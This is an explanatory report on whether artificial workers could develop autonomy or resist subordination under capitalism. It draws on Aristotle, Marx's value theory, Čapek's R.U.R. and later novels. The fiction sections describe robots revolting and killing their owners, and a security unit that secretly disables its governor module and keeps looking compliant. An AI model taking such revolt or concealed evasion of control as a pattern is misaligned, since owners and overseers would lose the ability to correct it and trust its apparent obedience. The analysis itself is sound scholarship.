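# Whether artificial workers could develop autonomy or resist subordination under capitalist production

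## What the question asks

An artificial worker is a manufactured system, such as a robot, an android or a piece of software, that an owner uses in production in place of a human worker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", imagined a population of such workers who turn on the people they serve. Marxists, philosophers and economists have argued ever since over whether something built to work could acquire purposes of its own, object to its position and act against it. AI agents have made the question less remote. These are present-day AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Most of them run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text.

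The question here is whether the machines themselves might resist. People who lose their jobs to machines may also resist, and often have, but that is a separate subject with its own literature.

"Autonomy" has two meanings. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without step-by-step guidance. Philosophers usually set a stricter standard, under which an autonomous being sets its own ends or can at least reject the ends that others give it. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but nobody expects it to reject the goal of cleaning the floor.

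### Living tools

Aristotle considers the idea of tools replacing workers in *Politics*, written around 350 BC. He divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. He describes the slave as a living possession or, in another common translation, a living tool, meaning a human being who belongs wholly to somebody else and carries out that person's will. He then supposes that if every instrument could do its own work, like the moving statues of Daedalus in Greek legend, and if the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre by themselves, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

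Aristotle was explaining why masters do need slaves, and there is no sign that he expected such a shuttle to exist. His imaginary tools work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others", so they are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. In another passage he reversed the comparison and called a tool "a sort of inanimate slave".

The artificial worker combines the two ideas, because it works by itself, like the self-weaving shuttle, and is property that does a person's work, like the slave. Nobody has to explain why a shuttle obeys, but a slave has a mind, so Aristotle needed an argument for why the slave should obey. He claimed that some people can follow reason in others without possessing it themselves, that slavery is good for them, and that they and their masters have a common interest. He conceded that where the relation rests merely on law and force "the reverse is true", and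 he reported that some of his contemporaries thought all slavery contrary to nature and unjust. As an artificial worker becomes less like the shuttle and more like the slave, there is more in it that could rebel, and its obedience needs more explanation.

By the nineteenth century something close to the self-moving shuttle existed, and Marx quoted Aristotle's passage about it with some sarcasm in *Capital Volume One* (1867). The mills had lengthened the working day instead of freeing people from work, because their owners gained from every extra hour the machines ran. Marx described factory machinery as an automaton that would produce for ever if not for "the weak bodies and the strong wills of its human attendants". Replacing the attendants with machines would rid an owner of the weak bodies, and the question about artificial workers is, in short, whether it would also rid him of the strong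 wills.

### Capitalist production and its vocabulary

Capitalist production is production for profit in which one group owns the means of production (buildings, machines, materials) and directs the work of those who do not. A class, in the Marxist sense, is a group of people who share a position in that arrangement, whatever they think of one another. The owners are one class and the proletariat is another. Rodin, in *Robo-Revolution* (2019), a study of robot uprisings along Marxist lines, describes the proletariat as the wage workers who have no property and live entirely by selling their labour.

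Strictly, workers sell labour-power, the capacity to work. Marx defines it as the mental and physical capabilities that a human being exercises whenever he produces something useful, and he insists that this capacity differs from the work itself, just as the capacity to digest differs from digestion. The worker sells the capacity for a period of time, and the work done in that period belongs to the buyer.

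Such a sale requires the worker to be free in what Marx calls a "double sense". He must legally own his labour-power, so that he can sell it, and he must be "free" of anything else to sell or live on, so that he has to. He must also sell it only for a limited time, because somebody who sold it once and for all would turn himself "from an owner of a commodity into a commodity", a slave. Today's factory robot is in the slave's position, since its owner bought it outright and it has nothing to sell. The same is true of an AI agent that a firm rents by the hour, because the rent goes to the company that owns the agent.

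On this theory, profit comes from the gap between what labour-power costs and the value it can add. Marx illustrates this with a cotton spinner, using figures he admits are arbitrary. A day's labour-power costs three shillings, the price of the spinner's daily necessities, and six hours of spinning add three shillings of value to the cotton. But the mill owner has paid for a twelve-hour day, so the other six hours add three more shillings, which he keeps as profit.

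| | If the spinner stops after 6 hours | If the spinner works 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s | 20s |
| Wear of the spindles | 2s | 4s |
| Wages | 3s | 3s |
| Value of the yarn | 15s | 30s |
| Left for the owner | 0 | 3s |

The three shillings in the last cell are surplus-value: the value that workers add beyond the value of their wages, which the owner keeps.

Marx calls money spent on cotton and spindles constant capital, because its value reappears in the product without growing. In his example, a machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days passes on £1 of value a day, and can never pass on more than it cost. He calls wages variable capital, because the labour they buy adds new value and can add more than its price. Machines are constant capital, so an artificial worker would seem to create no surplus-value, however much it produces, though Marxists dispute whether that follows.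 Marx's theory of value is itself controversial, and not only among his opponents. Cohen (1979), in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation*, argued that the theory is not a suitable basis for the Marxist charge that capitalism exploits workers, and that the charge has a different foundation.

Subordination, the last of the basic terms, does not depend on any theory of value. A worker is subordinate when an owner decides the worker's tasks and pace, keeps the product, and can end the worker's employment or, with a machine, its existence. In Marx's account of the capitalist workshop, the labourer works under the capitalist's control and the product belongs to the capitalist. He compares the buyer's right to use a day's labour-power to the right to use a horse hired for the day. Workers can be subordinate whether or not they mind, so the term covers both a contented servant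 and a machine to which nothing matters. It is therefore easy to show that artificial workers are subordinate, but their subordination is little evidence that they would revolt.

### Malfunction, complaint, refusal, organised resistance, revolution

Films and headlines call almost anything that goes wrong with a robot a revolt. At least five different events hide under the word.

A malfunction is a failure with no purpose behind it. Marx remarks that a blunt knife reminds the user of the cutler who made it. The user may well be angry with the cutler when the knife spoils the work, but does not think the knife failed on purpose.

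A complaint is a protest in words from a worker who keeps working. Rodin supposes that advanced robots might one day begin to claim better working conditions; if they did so and then went back to the assembly line, that would be a complaint. A complaint is weak evidence that a worker has a grievance, and the absence of complaints is weak evidence that there is none. A machine that has learned from human writing can produce the words of a complaint without having a grievance, and frightened people complain less than their suffering warrants.

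A case counts as individual refusal or flight when one worker, acting alone and on purpose, withholds work, spoils it or leaves. Marx gives an example in a footnote about the slave states of the American South. He writes that the slave, whom ancient writers had classed as a speaking tool, proved to himself that he was a man by mistreating the animals and damaging the implements, and that slaveholders responded by issuing only heavy, clumsy tools that were hard to break. The evidence comes from travellers such as Frederick Law Olmsted, who was told that the tools a Northern farmer gave his hired men would not last a day in a Virginia cornfield. Olmsted's informants blamed carelessness, while Marx saw intention. It is impossible to tell from a broken hoe alone whether someone broke it on purpose, and the same is true of a robot that has stopped working. Rodin mentions a fictional borderline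 case, the robots in *R.U.R.* who respond to debilitating work by suddenly malfunctioning.

In organised resistance, many workers act together for a shared aim, as in a strike. The standard example is the English factory workers of the first half of the nineteenth century, whose "gradually surging revolt", as Marx puts it, forced Parliament to shorten the working day. The mill owners kept their mills, and they made up much of their loss by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to mind.

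A revolution changes ownership itself. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved plantation workers began a revolt in 1791 that ended the ownership of people there and led to Haiti's independence in 1804. The proletarian revolution Marx expected would go further and abolish private ownership of the means of production. Rodin distinguishes both from a coup, which only replaces one ruling group with another, and says much of science fiction depicts coups. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer sends an army of robots against human beings, but most of the robots are still following orders, only from a different source.

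From here on, resistance means intentional action against one's own subordinate position. This includes refusal, organised resistance and revolution, but not malfunction or complaint. The amount of damage an event does doesn't help classify it, since a faulty valve can destroy a factory and a well-run strike may leave every machine intact.

### Four conditions

Artificial workers would need four things before they could resist effectively: ends that their owner did not set, a stake in the outcome, the means to act together, and leverage. The following sections use these conditions to weigh the arguments. Each condition has a history in the literature, but the grouping is specific to this report.

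The first question is whether an artificial worker could have ends of its own, because without them it could not resist. Marx says that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he builds it. Human workers also have a purpose in mind, and they can have more than one. A spinner works to the mill owner's purpose all day and still has others of his own. An artificial worker whose ends all came from its owner might do terrible harm in pursuing them, but it would have no other ends to set against them. It is hard to say what counts as an end of one's own. People get many of their ends from parents, schools and employers, so "not set by the owner" cannot simply mean "without an outside cause".

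Having a stake means that things can go better or worse for the worker itself. Wage workers clearly have one. Marx measures the value of labour-power by the food, clothing, fuel and housing that keep a worker and his children alive, and a worker who cannot sell his labour-power has no wage to buy them with. It is much less clear that robots have a stake. One of the managers in *R.U.R.*, whom Rodin quotes, wonders what they would do with their wages. A system can also pursue an end without having a stake in it. A chess program pursues checkmate, but as far as anyone can tell, losing does not make it worse off.

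Workers need the means to act together only for organised resistance and revolution, since a single worker can refuse without them. They have to be able to reach one another, see that they share a position, and rely on one another enough to act at the same time. In Rodin's summary of Marx, industry gave the proletariat some of these means by concentrating production and improving the connections between enterprises. A designer of artificial workers can choose whether to include such connections.

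Leverage is the loss that workers can impose on an owner by stopping or obstructing work. Marx cites a measure of it from a cotton magnate named Ashworth, who said that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless for the time being, while a hand who leaves the mill does the same to £100,000. By those figures, the mill hand idles more than a million times as much capital. But they come from an employer, in a conversation that supported the case for longer hours, and they overstate the mill hand's leverage. One absence stops a whole mill only if nobody can take the missing person's place, and Marx adds that machinery throws people out of work, creating a surplus population that has to accept the owners' terms. Leverage is therefore roughly the cost of an hour's stoppage multiplied by the hours an owner needs to find a replacement. Artificial workers may one day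 run things that are ruinously expensive to stop, but they will have very little leverage if the owner can switch them off and have identical copies at work within the hour.

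## Fictional workers who rebel, desert or stay at work

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, a company that manufactures robots could replace any of its workers within the hour. On the day the play opens, it has 347,000 robots in its storeroom and makes fifteen thousand more every day. By the last act, the robots have nevertheless killed every human except one. The play sets out the steps that lead to this in some detail, and its characters argue about which of them mattered.

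Čapek first thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři*, from the Latin for work. In a 1933 newspaper article, which Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) prints in English, he recalled telling his brother Josef that the name seemed a bit literal. Josef suggested *Roboti* instead. The Czech word *robota* means drudgery and, more specifically, the unpaid work that commoners owed to aristocrats in feudal times, according to Brno Region's website. The name therefore connects Čapek's modern factory workers to serfdom.

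Čapek's robots are made of flesh. The factory mixes their tissue like dough and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, in the MIT Press Reader, stresses the play's debt to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), where a scientist also creates life and suffers for it. However, Shelley's creature was a single experiment and was not intended as a worker.

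### The worker with the fewest needs

The managing director, Harry Domin, tells the company's history to Helena Glory, a visitor who has come on behalf of a League of Humanity to set the robots free. Old Rossum, a scientist, discovered a substance that behaves like living tissue and spent ten years trying to build a complete human being with it, down to the appendix. His nephew, young Rossum, thought this ridiculous. He wanted a workforce, so he left out whatever weaving or arithmetic does not require, such as feeling happy or playing the violin. Domin asks Helena what kind of worker is best. She suggests an honest and dedicated one, but Domin says it is the cheapest, "The one that has the least needs."

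The robots are designed without the first two of the four conditions, ends of their own and a stake in what happens to them. When Helena refuses to believe that the typist, Sulla, is a robot, Domin offers to have Sulla cut open as proof. Sulla does not object. She says she does not understand dying and knows only that she would "cease to move".

Young Rossum makes robots cheap by removing the needs that a wage worker's pay must cover. Nobody in the office mentions that those needs also make people come to work. The company cannot starve a robot into working by withholding its wages, so it depends entirely on the robots having no reason to stop.

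The second cause is the falling price of robots. According to Busman, the commercial director, a robot cost ten thousand dollars fifteen years earlier and now costs a hundred and twenty, clothes included. It runs for three quarters of a cent an hour and does the work of two and a half people. Because robots cut costs, factories without them go bankrupt, and the whole world's production soon depends on robots.

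The robots' low price therefore gives them leverage, but only as a group. An owner can replace a single robot that stops work with another from the storeroom, at almost no cost. If all the robots stop, there are none left to replace them, and the human workers who used to do the job are out of practice. Nobody at the company planned this. Busman later says that the managers never controlled production and only responded to a flood of orders.

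An early sign of trouble is what the staff call "robot cramp", in which a robot occasionally goes silent, stands still, grinds its teeth or smashes whatever it is holding. Hallemeier, who runs the institute for robot psychology, first calls this "resistance", then a technical disorder. Domin thinks it is a production fault, and Helena says it is the robots' soul. The company scraps the affected robots, which solves its commercial problem but destroys the evidence of what caused the cramp.

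The play gives little support to Rodin's reading of these fits as a response to debilitating work. Nobody in it connects them with hard labour, and Helena had put Radius, the robot whose fit Čapek describes most fully, in the library so that he could read. In David Wyllie's English translation, Radius smashes moulds and models, which makes him sound like a machine-breaker, but in the Czech text at Project Gutenberg he attacks statues and pictures. The early fits may be the first signs that the robots have aims their owner did not set, or they may be malfunctions. Helena has no better evidence for her view than Domin has for his, though audiences are likely to side with her because they know the play is about a revolt.

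### Pain, temper and weapons

Dr Gall, the head of physiology, is already working on a related defect. Robots feel almost no pain, so they push their hands into machines and lose fingers without minding. He is developing nerves that will let them feel pain, "for good industrial reasons". When Helena asks whether this will make the robots happier, Gall says it will make them less happy but will be a technical improvement.

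Once a robot can feel pain, things can go badly for it, so it begins to have a stake in what happens to it. The owner adds pain to save money, which is also why young Rossum left out happiness. This is perhaps the easiest step in the play to imagine a real firm taking, because it requires neither sympathy for robots nor a wish to change their position. But a damage sensor that caused no suffering would protect the product just as well and give the robot no stake. The play also leaves unclear how many robots received the new nerves, and those that visibly feel pain on stage are ones that Gall altered in other ways too.

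Seven years after her first visit, Helena, now married to Domin, persuades Gall to secretly change the robots' character. She is afraid of them, and reasons that if they were a little more like people, they would understand people and could not hate them. When Domin hears of it, he says that nobody could hate man as much as man. Gall cannot manufacture a soul, so he raises what he calls the robots' irritability. He also gives Radius the biggest brain in the world.

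After the robot Radius has a fit, Gall checks his pupils, stabs his hand with a needle, sees him wince, and decides that the fit was not a cramp. Radius tells Helena that he will not work for her. He says that humans only give orders and cannot do what robots do, and that he wants no master. When she offers to have him put in charge of other robots, he answers that he wants to be the master of people.

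This is the play's first clear refusal, and it meets the first condition because Radius has a goal that his owner did not set and nobody at the company would have approved. He does not yet seem to have much of a stake, because he tells Helena she can send him to the scrap heap. She writes a note to save him.

By this time robots have also learned to fight. Human workers rose up and smashed them, and in Wyllie's version the robots received weapons to defend themselves. In the harsher Czech text, people armed the robots against the uprisings, and the robots killed many of the rebels. Their first military task was therefore to break a workers' revolt. Governments later used robots as soldiers. In the first act, a newspaper reports that a robot army has massacred more than seven hundred thousand people on its commander's orders.

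Weapons give workers a cruder form of leverage than a strike, since armed workers can seize a factory as well as stop it. Military training also teaches large numbers of robots to move together at a signal, which is part of the third condition. It does not help meet the first, because the soldiers who carried out the massacre were obeying. Gall calls it a crime to have taught the robots war. In Czech he calls them *živá práce*, "living labour", which is also Marx's term for the work of living people, as opposed to the past labour stored up in machines.

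### "Robots of the world!"

Helena's maid spells out a line in an old newspaper, syllable by syllable, about the first robot organisation, and decides it can't be important. The organisation has formed in the French port of Le Havre and issued a call to all the robots of the world. Wyllie translates Čapek's word *organizace* as "union", but it covers any sort of organisation, and this one makes no demands about hours or pay. In its leaflet, it orders robots to exterminate mankind, keep the factories, railways and mines intact, and then go back to work, because work must continue. The opening, "Robots of the world!", echoes the *Communist Manifesto*, but the leaflet doesn't call for a strike.

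The company had made it possible for the robots to act together by building one universal model and shipping it everywhere. When the telegrams stop and no boats come for a week, the managers fear the worst. Then the mail boat arrives exactly on schedule, and they drink to punctuality, which they take as proof that the human order has survived. The boat is carrying only bundles of the robots' leaflet, and Fabry, the technical director, observes that robots are very keen on punctuality.

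Domin cannot work out who issued the call. For years he has let missionaries and anarchists lecture the robots, without effect. Čapek leaves a clue in Damon, the best of Gall's altered robots. Gall sold him to a firm in Le Havre, and in the last act Damon speaks for the robot government. English audiences of the 1920s were less likely to notice this clue because Paul Selver's translation left Damon out. Selver combined two robot characters into one and toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

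Domin announces his remedy before he reads the leaflet, while he still thinks the revolt has failed. Every country will have its own factory, making robots of its own colour and language, and people will train each kind to hate the others, so nobody will be able to talk to them about brotherhood. The plan would remove only the third condition. Employers had long known how to set workers of one nationality against those of another, and Domin proposes to build that hostility in at the factory, but it is too late to try his plan.

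During the siege that follows, the managers look for somebody to blame. Gall blames his own alterations, which made the robots conscious of their strength. He says he altered a few hundred, which Busman calculates is about one robot in a million, with "practically no significance at all". Busman thinks the sheer number of robots caused the revolt, and that it was bound to happen once they outmatched human beings in strength.

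Neither man's explanation is enough alone. Without Gall's alterations, the millions of robots would have strength but no purpose to use it for, and without Busman's orders, Radius would be a lone angry robot. Together the explanations give a workable account, in which a few hundred robots with ends of their own could have commanded millions who did as they were told. The leaflet gives instructions to be carried out on command, and the robots who storm the house report to Radius in single words, like soldiers. On this reading the revolt is closer to what Rodin calls a coup than to a mass rising, because most of the robots have only changed masters. The last act is evidence against this reading, because robots identified only by number say that they wanted to become people, and that pain and horror have given them a soul. But Čapek doesn't say whether Gall had altered those robots too, so the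 question remains open.

The managers still believe they have leverage, because robots last twenty years at most and cannot reproduce, and the secret of making them is in old Rossum's manuscript. Domin had planned to sail away with it on a gunboat. He says the robots would have submitted after a month with the factory idle. In effect he was planning a lockout in which the managers would withhold the next generation of robots. He then learns that Helena burned both copies that morning. She wanted to stop the manufacture of robots because she blames them for people no longer having children. Busman then takes half a billion in cash and cheques out to the robots to buy them off. He dies when he touches the garden fence, which his colleagues have electrified, so it remains unknown what the robots would have done with the money.

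Alquist, the head of construction, is the only person to survive the attack. He has spent years laying bricks because it calms him, and Radius spares him for this reason: "He is a worker. He works with his hands like a robot." Radius briefly gives Alquist's work more weight than his being human. But he shows no solidarity with his fellow worker, and at once tells him that he will build houses and serve robots. The leaflet does not exempt human workers elsewhere either.

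In the last act of *R.U.R.*, the robots have won but need a human's help. They have extended their working hours and run out of room to store what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, they say it is for the next generation, but there won't be one, because without the formula the machines produce only lumps of flesh. They offer him any price for the formula, which he doesn't know. They have got rid of the owners but kept the owners' goal of output. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Damon says that to be like people it is necessary to dominate and murder, and refers him to the history books, so even the robots' wish to rule is copied from humans.

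Damon demands that Alquist experiment on living robots, and Alquist chooses him. Damon hesitates but submits. He screams during the experiment and staggers back, having discovered that it is better to be alive. Unlike Sulla in the opening scene, he has something to lose on the dissecting table. The second condition is therefore fully met, but only after the revolution it might have explained.

The play closes with two more of Gall's robots, Primus and a robot also named Helena, who each offer to die on the dissecting table in the other's place. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve. Neither was ordered to form this attachment or needs it for a job, and robot Helena is generally considered unfit for any work.

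### Three later variations

Later writers have kept the manufactured worker but changed the rest of the story. Three recent books each change mainly one of the four conditions, and the workers do not take over in any of them.

Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) gives its worker different goals. The narrator is a security unit, part machine and part organic tissue, which a company rents out to guard survey teams on distant planets. Publishers Weekly's review describes the unit as a corporate profit centre built of cheap parts. A governor module is supposed to punish it for any disobedience, but the unit has hacked the module before the story begins. It says in its first sentence that it could have become a mass murderer, but it then discovered the company's entertainment channels. Over the next 35,000 hours or so, about four years, it has spent most of its time on serials, films and books,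 and it describes itself as "still doing my job" in the extract that BingeBooks published.

The unit has goals of its own and something to lose. The Frumious Consortium's *All Systems Red by Martha Wells* (2021) notes that the corporations would render it down to spare parts if they found out what it had done, so working is partly a disguise. But the job also leaves room for what the unit wants, since guard duty is dull enough that it can think about the next episode. Radius wanted to be master of other people, which no job could have given him, while this worker mostly wants to be left alone, and for four years it can have that without leaving its post.

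Disabling the module was resistance, but the company saw no change because the unit still went where the contract sent it. A record of steady work is therefore poor evidence that a control is functioning, at least when the worker has a reason to hide, and equally poor evidence of resentment. When something tries to kill the survey team, the unit defends them well beyond what its disguise requires. It worked for years for an owner it despised, yet it deserts the people who treated it best. At the end of the book, the grateful clients buy it from the company and offer it a home, and it slips away alone on a cargo ship.

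In Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous* (2017), set in the twenty-second century, the law regards an intelligent robot much like a person born in debt. The robot has to work off the cost of its manufacture, for ten years at most, and is then due an autonomy key, which gives it control over its own programs. Employers can hold humans under similar contracts. Paladin, a newly built military robot, knows that owners interpret the ten-year limit loosely and that many robots are destroyed before their term ends.

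Unlike Čapek's robots, Paladin can look forward to freedom, and a robot that expects to be free has something to lose by rebelling. Even an unreliable promise of freedom can deter revolt, as long as the robot thinks waiting is more likely to free it than rebelling. Paladin's position resembles that of Marx's wage worker, who sells his labour-power only for a limited time, but Paladin never agreed to the arrangement and owes its debt because somebody chose to build it.

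Newitz adds a complication about ends. Once Paladin can inspect its own programs, it finds some that have been generating devotion to its masters, and it then has to wonder how much of its love for Eliasz, the human agent it works with, is its own. It stays with him. The key removes an owner's control over the robot's mind, but it does not tell the robot which of its wishes the owner put there. (A control program is only one way to make a loyal machine. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people do it by bringing software creatures up over many years.)

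*The Employees* (2018), by the Danish writer Olga Ravn, consists of numbered statements that the crew of a spaceship give to a committee from their employer. Martin Aitken translated it into English in 2020. Some of the crew are human and others are manufactured humanoids, and it is often hard to tell which is speaking. The committee is investigating how strange objects from a distant planet affect the crew and their work. Humans say they miss Earth, while humanoids describe longings that nobody programmed. One humanoid says that it may have been made but is now making itself.

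The crew therefore have plenty of complaints, as well as goals and something to lose. They eat and work side by side, but all their statements go to the committee, so the employer ends up knowing more about their grievances than they do. As order breaks down, humanoids and humans come into conflict with each other more than with their employer. Domin planned to divide his workers by nationality, and the division between made and born has much the same effect on Ravn's ship without anyone having to plan it. The crew also lack leverage, since the employer can load a dead humanoid into a new body, and when the trouble becomes serious it decides to terminate the crew and write off the ship.

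### Has fiction neglected the robot proletariat?

Rodin maintains that fiction has hardly explored a class-based revolution of robots, but her article is inconsistent about whether Capek's *R.U.R.* is an exception. In the introduction, she writes that the scenario has remained underexplored "Apart from Capek's initial play". In the conclusion, she writes that science fiction has not explored it yet, and she groups *R.U.R.* with the film *Blade Runner* (1982) among traditional revolts against slavery.

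The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are closer to slaves than to wage workers. When Helena says that people in her village have employed a robot to sweep the roads, Domin interrupts to say that they bought it. The robots have no wages or legal standing and are not free to leave. Their revolt resembles the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue more than the revolution Marx predicted among factory workers. The play's language is misleading because Čapek, writing within a few years of the Russian Revolution, described the revolt in proletarian terms. The robots issue a manifesto, form a Central Committee and spare a man because he works with his hands.

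The three later books support Rodin's claim if we apply a strict test, that a proletarian revolution needs wage workers. Wells's security unit is rented property. Newitz's robots are closer to wage workers because their bondage has a time limit, but they don't sell anything, and they don't start a revolution. Ravn calls her humanoids employees, but the employer owns their bodies and keeps the copies.

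Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars* (2016–17), which appeared before Rodin's article, contradicts a looser version of the claim. It begins with mining robots that belong to competing companies, become self-aware and unite against their owners. Their revolt seems "class-based" in any reasonable sense, because they rise as workers against companies, join with robots from rival firms and have no central computer directing them. A strict Marxist could still call this a slave revolt as well, since the robots are property.

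Wage-earning robots who revolt seem to be rare in fiction, perhaps because robots must be freed and left with nothing to live on before they can become a proletariat. That is enough for a whole plot, and most stories about robots end when they win their freedom or lose the fight for it. Rodin's scenario, in which owners release their robots to avoid paying for their upkeep, would be an unusual way to begin such a story.

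### What a story can establish

Fiction can show that a set of conditions could occur together. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek describes how workers designed without needs, and replaceable within the hour, could become a danger to their owners, a possibility that readers might reasonably have ruled out. The danger develops through a series of decisions that each have an ordinary motive, such as saving on repairs or filling an order, and nobody has to want a revolt. A story can also provide a possible counterexample to a generalisation. Anyone who holds that a machine able to disobey must turn on its owner has to explain why a fictional guard that frees itself and watches television could not exist.

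Even this holds only for the parts a writer spells out. Čapek gives details about prices, shipping and arms but is vague about minds. Gall raises the robots' irritability, and somehow they come to hate. Domin admits that he does not understand the science he is reciting. The play therefore makes a real argument that its economic elements are consistent with each other, but it only assumes that a thing built without a will can come to have one, and a sceptic would want to know how.

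A story cannot show that its events are likely. Suppose that a revolt like the one Čapek describes requires six developments: a worker built to be cheap, worldwide adoption, the ability to feel pain, a change of temperament, weapons and an organisation, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before. The chance of all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, and a revolt might happen in other ways, so the calculation doesn't set an upper limit on the overall risk. It does show that a series of events can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

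Readers tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail cannot make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be less probable. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made the story easier to believe. Every motive Čapek adds to his play has the same effect on an audience.

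The number of robot revolts in fiction is also no evidence of what artificial workers would do if left to themselves. Robots rebel in many books and films because revolt holds an audience's interest, while a robot that works for twenty years and wears out offers little drama. The number of such stories could affect how real machines behave, since developers train language models on human writing, including fiction, but experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

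## Whether a machine can be a worker in Marx's sense

Everybody in *R.U.R.* calls the robots workers, but Marx would have classed them with cotton and spindles, as things whose value passes into the product. If he was right, a robot uprising could be a catastrophe but not a workers' revolution, because the robots would not be workers in his sense.

Marxists disagree about whether Marx was right, and those who agree with him give different reasons. Some think machines lack a human ability that a cleverer machine might acquire, while others think they lack only a social position, which a law could give them. Much of the recent argument took place in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut* after *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Wright, 2021) defended Marx against the objection that machines make profits too.

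### An automated workshop

On Marx's theory a machine only passes on its cost, while labour can add more value than its wages. To see what follows when owners automate, take a furniture workshop, with invented figures. Each week the owner spends £200 on materials and £120 on wages, and the joiners add £240 of new value to the wood. The furniture sells for £440, so the owner keeps £120 as surplus-value. (The example ignores the cost of tools.)

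The owner then dismisses the joiners and installs a machine that does the same work for £120 a week in wear, power and repairs. On Marx's account the machine passes on its £120 and adds nothing more, so a week's furniture now contains only £320 of value. But the other workshops still employ joiners, which keeps the going price at £440. Buyers pay the same whether joiners or a machine made the furniture, so the owner still makes a £120 profit each week.

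| | Every workshop employs joiners | One workshop has the machine | Every workshop has the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| Wages | £120 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the machine | 0 | £120 | £120 |
| New value that labour adds | £240 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a week's furniture | £440 | £440 | £320 |
| Left for the owner | £120 | £120 | 0 |

With these figures the first owner gains nothing by switching, since the machine costs what the joiners did. A machine that cost £90 would leave him £150 a week, or let him cut his prices and take customers from his rivals, who would then have to buy machines too. Once they all have one, on Marx's account, the price falls to the cost of the wood and the machine, and the owners lose their profits even though each acted sensibly.

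In Marx's theory the machine creates no surplus, so the first owner's £120 is usually explained as a transfer from elsewhere in the economy. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a firm with a monopoly on some robot. The firm can charge whatever the goods would cost to make without the robot and keep the difference, but Ross thinks it only takes this profit from its competitors. A very profitable robot factory is therefore not evidence for or against Marx, since he and his critics both expect the first firm to automate to do well.

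Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Marx's rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus-value, *c* constant capital and *v* variable capital. The workshop with joiners has a rate of 120/(200 + 120), or 37.5 per cent. If machines take over half the joiners' work at the same cost, *c* rises to 260 while *v* and *s* both fall to 60, and the rate drops to about 19 per cent. With no joiners left, it is zero. The article concludes that capitalism would then make no sense, because nobody invests for no return. Ross quotes the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who called full automation the "absolute inner limit" of capitalist production. Mandel expected capital to resist automation well before that limit, but Ross expects competition to force it through.

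### Why competition spares the profit on joiners

The owner who employs joiners also spends £320 and sells for £440, but Ross argues that competition doesn't wipe out this profit as it does the profit from robots. If a robot makes goods worth more than it cost, investors will build more robots, the goods will become plentiful, and their price will fall until the robot's lifetime output is worth no more than the robot. No firm manufactures workers in this way. Employers could still bid against each other for joiners and push wages up from £120 towards £240. Wages stay down because joiners have nothing to sell except their labour-power and must take the terms on offer, while the owners as a class hold the workshops.

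This explains low wages better than it explains worthless machines. Investors normally stop building robots before the return reaches zero, because they could earn more by investing elsewhere, and the price then settles at cost plus the usual rate of profit. Ross could reply that a wholly automated economy has no usual rate of profit, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

Ross also imagines a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six making a widget. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, competition drives the price of the widget to zero, and the owner has useful goods but no profit. Ross treats the robot as a slave and concludes that slaves yield no surplus-value. The calculation works only if robots can multiply until they are no longer scarce. Land, energy and metal would normally run short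 first, and their owners could still charge for them. Real slaves multiplied slowly and worked scarce land, and the cotton they picked still sold for a price. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated in 1958 that slaves in the American South brought their owners about as good a return as other investments of the time.

Gil Schaeffer, replying to Wright in Cosmonaut, thinks the whole distinction comes from keeping "two sets of accounting books". Suppose a machine takes 500 days' labour to make and helps to produce 500,000 articles. Counting 24-hour days, it passes on 1.44 minutes of labour to each article. If a worker's lifetime upkeep also takes 500 days' labour, and the worker helps to produce the same number of articles, the same bookkeeping has the worker passing on 1.44 minutes to each and adding no new value. Marx would object that a worker can labour for longer than it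 takes to produce his upkeep. Schaeffer replies that a machine also gives back more than it cost, or no capitalist would buy it. Ross answers that Schaeffer confuses more goods with more value, since a machine that doubles the output of chairs may just halve their price.

Some mathematics supports Schaeffer's suspicion. Suppose a farming district sows 50 tonnes of corn, feeds its workers another 30 and harvests 100. If we count in labour, the workers produce more than they eat. If we count in corn, 80 tonnes have turned into 100, and corn seems to be the one input that yields more than it takes to produce. The economist John Roemer, an unorthodox Marxist, proved in 1982 that in any economy that makes profits, any commodity that goes directly or indirectly into making all the others can take labour's place in the calculation. Wright accepts the point, and mentions surplus oil and energy as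 well as corn. Arithmetic alone therefore can't show that labour is special, and anyone who thinks it is has to point to something about workers.

Miklos Szalai suggests that the difference between labour and machines lies in the terms on which they are sold. In *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (Cosmonaut, 2022), he accepts that machines very likely create new value but thinks their buyers have to pay for it. If a machine costs £120 to build and adds £240 to the value of a workshop's furniture, it is worth up to £240 to the workshop, and its maker sets the price with this in mind. The workshop's joiners also add £240, but they cannot hold out for that much because they need the wage. Labour would then be the only source of *unpaid* surplus.

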